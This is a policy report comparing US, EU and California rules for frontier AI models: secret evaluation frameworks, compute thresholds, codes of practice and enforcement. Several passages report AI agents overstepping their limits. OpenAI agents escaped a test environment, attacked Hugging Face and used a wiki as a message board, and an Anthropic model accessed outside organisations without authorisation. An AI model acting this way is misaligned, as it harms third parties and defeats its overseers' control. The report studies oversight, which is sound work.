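The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. A day later, officials discussed it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The officials did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and companies outside the meetings did not know what it contained. The order required the benchmark to be classified but left the White House free to publish the rest.

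In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller developers objected on commercial grounds, and critics worried that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, listed what outsiders would not learn, including the evaluation criteria and the identity of the trusted partners.

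Later attempts to get the framework published failed. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

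A review process exists, but outsiders know little about how it works. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but declined to name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In Astra's case, the public learned of the danger from OpenAI.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings about particular models. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to pause these reports while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarises. Cairncross's office later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House.

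That arrangement makes the tests harder to trust, because it lacks the separation between assessors and rule-makers that McCray and colleagues found in the five programmes they singled out. If testers report to the White House, which also decides whether to ask a company for a delay, they may feel pressure to find the result it wants. The pressure could be to overstate or understate the risk, because an administration may want to restrain a company it dislikes or speed up an American launch ahead of a Chinese one.

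The centre, now called CAISSI because the administration refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" or SI, still publishes work on how to test models. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users. A month earlier, the company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem should help agencies judge the risk of particular models. Better methods are useful, but they don't show what the government found when it tested GPT-5.6 or Fable 5.

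### The September accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amazon, whose researchers had reported the Fable bypass, did not sign, and neither did Microsoft.

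The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some in early December with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
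| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is keeping its commitments |

Hiring an auditor is only a start, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services and could gain from stricter requirements, but the question is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one unless somebody sets standards for the work.

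None of the five steps depends on what a model can do, and the timetable includes no procedure for what follows if an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord may improve how companies manage risk between launches, but it would not have settled whether Fable 5 should go offline.

### What secrecy costs

The public could see what the government did in both June cases, but learned little about what triggered it, what evidence supported it or how it would end.

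| | Process under the June order | Letter to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Classified cyber threshold | A reported bypass, with no published standard for how serious it must be | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an Axios source |
| Evidence | Classified benchmark | No technical case published | CAISI tests, results not published |
| Response | Up to 30 days' access if the developer agrees | Licence required for all foreign nationals | Launch limited to about 20 approved companies |
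| Who decides | NSA director labels the model, developer chooses whether to take part | Commerce Secretary | White House offices asked, OpenAI agreed |
| How it ends | After 30 days at most | When the Commerce Secretary chooses | After further tests and talks |

Speed was the main benefit. Fable went offline three days after its release, while the Amsterdam court took almost three months to act against Grok. If the Amazon bypass had unlocked the model's full abilities, a delay that long could have been very harmful. Some secrecy is also justified, because a published bypass would help attackers and a public benchmark would let developers train their models to score just below the threshold.

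Officials can describe a standard without revealing how a particular bypass works. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A government could announce that it will act above a certain score and keep the details of each case secret. Companies would have to accept scoring by officials as well as by the developer. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first criterion, and if officials disagreed, the dispute would be about the score on a specific criterion.

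Other developers can't prepare for restrictions unless the triggers are public. The published record of the Anthropic case contained no standard that Fable had failed, so a company about to launch a model in July 2026 could not learn from it how strong its filters had to be. The company could safely conclude only that it should talk to officials early and stay on good terms with them. That favours large companies with offices in Washington over small ones, whether or not their models are safer.

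Withheld evidence also makes it hard to rule out bad motives. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and some observers suspected that the June letter continued that dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about a class of models and not just one company. But Anthropic got an order rather than a request, which might reflect its reported refusal to withdraw Fable, the fact that Fable was already on the market, or hostility toward the company. The Center for American Progress imagines a worse case, in which an administration secretly gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party.

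Officials also have less chance to learn from what happened. The record should show whether the controls on Fable prevented serious attacks or were a false alarm, so that officials know whether to act as quickly next time or set a higher threshold for intervening. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to take such judgments on "institutional faith". An independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine both June cases and publish a conclusion without the technical details.

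The least developed part of the restrictions was the process for lifting them. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the official who had restricted them, and he kept the power to do it again. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies go to court. An expiry date would also help, as it does with Europe's conditional drug licences. If such an order lapsed after 21 days unless the department renewed it and published its reasons, officials could still have kept Fable offline for the full 18 days in June without publishing reasons.

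## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and Code of Practice

The European Union's strictest rules for AI models have a public trigger, unlike the American restrictions of June 2026, whose trigger outsiders could not see. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold without a new law, and a Code of Practice provides the technical detail.

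### How a model enters and leaves the category

A developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over it.

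Article 52, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. For example, a company that trained a large model badly could show that the model scores below much older ones. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

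The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

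The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislators gave it in advance. The European Parliament or the Council of member states can block the measure within three months, or six if either asks for more time. By comparison, the EU took about eight months to pass the omnibus bill that banned nudification tools. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. It also lets the Commission add benchmarks.

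However, Article 51 sets no date for a review, so the threshold falls short of McCray and colleagues' standard for planned adaptation. The text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

### The duties that follow

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate it, including by trying to break its safeguards; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

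These duties took effect in August 2025. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The category is broad. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, places GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in it. GPT-4, released in 2023, gave at most a mild advantage in OpenAI's early biology test, yet it is in the same legal category as Astra. Article 55 does not specify how much more a developer must do for the more dangerous model, and leaves that to the Code.

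### What the Code asks of developers

Independent experts drafted the Code's safety and security chapter at the Commission's invitation. The published version, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every signatory must assess. Three of them involve misuse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
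- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The fourth is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, but the Code gives them more discretion over which to include.

For each risk, the developer sets its own tiers. It must define them mainly by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next one. METR (2025) published a sample framework that any developer can copy, with sections for these items.

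Requiring measurable tiers partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's biology tests, because a company should be able to say which test result would cross a measurable tier. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas Koessler and colleagues would have regulators decide.

A signatory of the Code may continue developing or offering a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own general promise to pause, but it still had this commitment because it had signed the Code. Anthropic also writes the criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the commitment in practice.

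The company carries out a full assessment before putting the model on the market. During development, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses in advance, such as a date, an amount of training compute, or a decision to give more people access. After release, it must update its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if it has reason to think its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This schedule would catch some changes that pre-launch tests miss, such as a new tool that makes an old model more dangerous.

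Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators assess their models. They can skip this step if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. To count as similarly safe, the new model must pose no materially different dangers, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known difference in design or safeguards that would likely raise the risk. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, notes that a developer usually has enough information to make this comparison only for its own models.

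Compared with Astra, GPT-6 Sol would probably pass on benchmark scores. But under the last condition, OpenAI would also have to show that Sol's weaker safeguards did not offset the lower risk from its weaker capabilities.

Each company must review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework is inadequate or that the company is not following it. It must explain every change in a log and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Code therefore allows revisions like the one Anthropic made in May 2025, eight days before the company had to meet a security standard, but a regulator now receives the reasons and can challenge them.

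### Who signed

The Code is voluntary. The signatories listed by the European Commission (2025) in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 but must show compliance another way. Signing therefore makes compliance simpler and more predictable, and the Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not prevent every harm, however. xAI had signed the safety chapter months before Grok's image editing caused harm that is not among the four named risks.

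### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise developers of general-purpose models for ignoring these duties. Its enforcement powers, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also penalise developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

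The digital omnibus, the package that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this part. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2027 and 2028, but not the rules for general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it learn about problems that developers leave out of their reports. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 recipients got the requests, most of them companies without regular informal contact with the office.

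OpenAI and Anthropic did have such contact and had voluntarily handed over documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests to these companies too, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests followed two incidents in the summer, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Neither case was misuse, since no person directed the attacks. But the questions cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor use of their models, which also matter for stopping criminals.

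The inquiry depends partly on whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, an unsettled legal question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Some lawyers conclude that internal testing is outside the Commission's authority.

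There are also good arguments that the Act can apply before a model is released. Developers must notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before release. The Act's research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a break-in at a real company might count as such testing, although the developer never intended it. But if the lawyers are right, a company could develop a model as capable as Astra for months without any duty under the Act, even though OpenAI's framework treats that period as dangerous.

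It is also hard for outsiders to check whether companies meet the deadlines for reporting incidents. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. On 5 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said it had received a report but would not say when it had received it. Cornelißen cites an account that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

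On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It would normally first hold a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The dialogue gives the developer a hearing, which Anthropic did not get before the American letter of June, but it may be too slow for an attack already under way.

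By early December, the Commission had not announced any fine or restriction under these powers. In October it was still working on the procedure. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. A long limit helps an office with a small staff, but a fine imposed after ten years would do little about a model that its developer had already retired.

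### The cyber-capable models of 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the AI Office could request access but not require it. Asked about its capacity to deal with such models, the Commission said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

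The first hands-on testing the Commission announced was done by a different body, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic gave the model to its first partners. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes the Commission as crediting "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and adds that ENISA already had OpenAI's Astra, which had been on the market for a week. Abdullahi's *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic had a newer model that ENISA could not test.

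American export controls explain some of the delay, but Washington lifted them on 30 June, and the Commission could have demanded access from 2 August. Its reasons for continuing to negotiate are not public. It may have preferred cooperation to a legal fight over a model that only selected organisations could use. European officials began testing Mythos 5 long after American officials did, too late to influence how Anthropic first released it.

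Meanwhile the Commission worked on defence, presenting an action plan on cybersecurity and AI in July. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen warned that AI can create exploits in minutes or hours, whereas a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market. That price gap matters more for misuse than training compute does, because it determines how many criminals can afford an attack.

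### The case for a compute threshold

The Act's recitals justify using compute as a trigger because it gives early notice, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. Capability tests can't give that notice because nobody can run them until the model exists. They also leave more room for dispute. An auditor can check compute use against billing records, while Anthropic and OpenAI both had to rely on contested judgments to decide whether their models had crossed a capability threshold.

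The threshold also excludes small companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model that meets the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and describes the 10²⁵ figure as an initial way to capture the most advanced models. This use of the threshold resembles the first filter that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Developers whose models meet the threshold must test them, and the Code's tiers then determine which safeguards the results require.

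### How quickly the filter ages

The main objection to the compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to an ability that at first requires 10²⁵ operations.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Share of the threshold |
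|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 100% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.8% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 0.5% |

After three years, the ability needs fewer than 10²³ operations, the level at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. The estimated rate of improvement is uncertain and probably varies between abilities, but even if efficiency only tripled each year, the ability would need 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations after two years, or 11% of the 10²⁵ threshold.

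DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave an early sign that models below the threshold can be nearly as capable as the best, a problem Pinsent Masons also discusses. In early 2025 its models came close to the best American ones, yet training its V3 model took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. The estimate assumes six operations per active parameter per training token, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens.

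An old ability, such as those of GPT-4, may not need special rules when it appears in a model below the EU's compute threshold. The concern is a dangerous ability that first appears in a very large model. If that model took 10²⁶ operations to train and training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model below the threshold could match it about 15 months later. The wait may be shorter, because Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations. Fifteen months may be enough to repair the software flaws that the first model found, but probably not to prepare a health system for new biological threats.

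The Commission can change the threshold, but its two aims require opposite changes. To single out the most advanced models, it would have to raise the threshold as more companies become able to afford 10²⁵ operations. To keep covering a fixed level of danger, it would have to divide the threshold by six every year, which would soon bring in hundreds of harmless models and overwhelm a unit of 36 people.

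Training compute also misses some sources of danger. A model may perform better when given more computation at the time of use, which the threshold does not count. A specialised model for designing molecules might help a skilled chemist make a poison even if it was trained with a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations, and the rules would not apply to it because it is not general-purpose.

The power to designate smaller models is meant to fill these gaps, but someone has to notice the danger first. Developers of models below the compute threshold have no duty to test for systemic risks or to tell the Commission what they find. The AI Office could miss fewer dangerous models by running short cyber and biology tests on the strongest models below the threshold and fully evaluating only those that score well. The benchmarks that the Commission may add under Article 51 could then bring a capable small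 model under the rules regardless of where the compute threshold is set.

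## California's vetoed and enacted frontier AI bills

Two California bills set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take care to prevent catastrophes and to pay penalties if their failures did damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025, he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which lets developers write their own safety rules but makes it illegal for the largest developers to break them. By Newsom's count, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in 2024, so a state law reaches much of the industry.

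### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of these models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill addressed "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and harms of similar gravity.

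Before training a model, developers would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", in the bill's words as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm or materially help someone else cause it. They could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of doing either. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

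The bill gave no test score or probability at which a risk became unreasonable. Negligence law similarly requires drivers to take reasonable care without listing the right speed for every bend, and courts decide case by case what that means. Such a standard can become stricter as models improve, without any change to the law. But courts see thousands of car accidents a year and would ideally see very few AI catastrophes, so developers might have waited a long time to learn what the standard required.

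Under SB 1047, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill's duties would have applied before any harm occurred, but these penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted this limit in August 2024 after Anthropic and others objected to penalties before any harm.

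### The veto and the expert report

The veto followed heavy lobbying, including an unusual intervention by eight of California's members of Congress. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to judging models by their cost and size. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for where people used a model, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

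The complaint about size has some merit. SB 1047 required a state agency to update the compute thresholds every year from 2027, a fairly strong provision for adaptation. But the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so the agency could not have extended the bill to a cheap model designed for making toxins. The complaint about where people use a model is less convincing for misuse. The harm an error could do depends heavily on the setting, such as a hospital, but someone who wants help with a weapon can ask for it in an ordinary chat window.

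Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. In June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would design their own safety practices, since they know most about their models, and the state would make sure it could check their claims. The experts recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system. They considered compute a useful threshold but thought it worked best combined with other measures.

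Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. He expanded it in July 2025 to follow these recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill changed again before it passed, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes some of those changes to lobbying by the technology industry.

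### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
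|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a model | Barred if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed if the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required, but large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
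| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the compute line | A state agency updates it every year | A state agency makes recommendations every year and the legislature decides |

A large developer must explain in its framework how it sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

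The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Two kinds of misuse can count: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The second would cover a criminal who has an agent attack a power company unsupervised, but it might not cover a skilled hacker who does the same damage while directing the model at each step, even though experts with AI help could be the greater danger.

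SB 53 also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of large, general model that underlies today's chatbots. A company therefore can't excuse its model's advice by showing that a competitor's foundation model gives the same advice.

The whistleblower provisions protect employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden test result may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

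Newsom had called adaptability critical, but the law he signed is in one way harder to adapt than the bill he vetoed. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must consider whether the law's definitions still fit and advise the legislature, which can ignore the advice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an earlier draft had given the attorney general power to make rules, but the final version replaced that power with these recommendations.

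### Binding companies to their own thresholds

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked mainly embarrassment. A large developer in California can now face a penalty for doing so, or for making materially false statements about its compliance. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to follow its framework when it concluded in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical.

The state does not decide how strict those rules should be. Suppose two companies use the same test to measure how much a model helps with biological weapons. One promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 30%, the other for any model above 80%. Both then release models that score 50%, and neither adds safeguards. Only the first company has broken the law, although the two models are equally dangerous. A company that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to set high or vague thresholds.

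A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change. The penalties are also small relative to these companies' revenue. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

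### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came within six weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. This programming model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cyber capability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said the High rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

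OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, though it admitted it had no definitive test and had relied on indirect ones. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

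The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The disputed safeguards concern a model's own misbehaviour more than misuse, but the same problem could arise with any threshold. An unclear promise does little to bind a company that can decide later what it meant. Courts often read unclear insurance contracts against the insurer, because the insurer wrote them. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

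Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company could have complied by rewriting the sentence in advance.

### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, is the most detailed study of SB 53's first year. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and see it mainly as a way to ease the evidence dilemma of acting too early or too late. The law makes companies disclose what they know, and legislators can use this to write better rules later.

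They also identify several weaknesses. California needs more people and organisations able to test models and check companies' claims, and it needs to ensure that it hears enough about serious incidents. It has yet to deal with the possibility that AI could fully automate its own development. Much depends on early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. Their sympathy for the approach is unsurprising, since one of them, Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 report. He now works at Anthropic, and another of the study's writers has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

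The weakness in incident reporting became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring is also reportable, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

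SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours if the model was large enough. The bill counted a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of controls, as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been hurt. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

The attack tested whether the law produces evidence, although it was not a case of misuse. The state got much of its information by other means. It opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, withheld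 information from investigators and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These are allegations, and OpenAI had not yet responded when Johnson (2026) reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. As in the Grok case, officials could act under existing law where newer rules fell short.

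In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed two laws that set up a system for independent organisations and auditors to assess AI models.

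The resulting proposals go well beyond SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

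### What the compute line still covers

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. This is a strong reason to doubt the threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts. Most of the year's Claude models are therefore probably not "frontier models" under the law.

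Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53, because a single model above the compute threshold makes it a frontier developer. Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having exceeded the threshold. But the duties to publish a framework and a report for each release apply only to models above it. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models anyway, but the state can't enforce those promises through SB 53, just as it couldn't enforce any company's before 2026.

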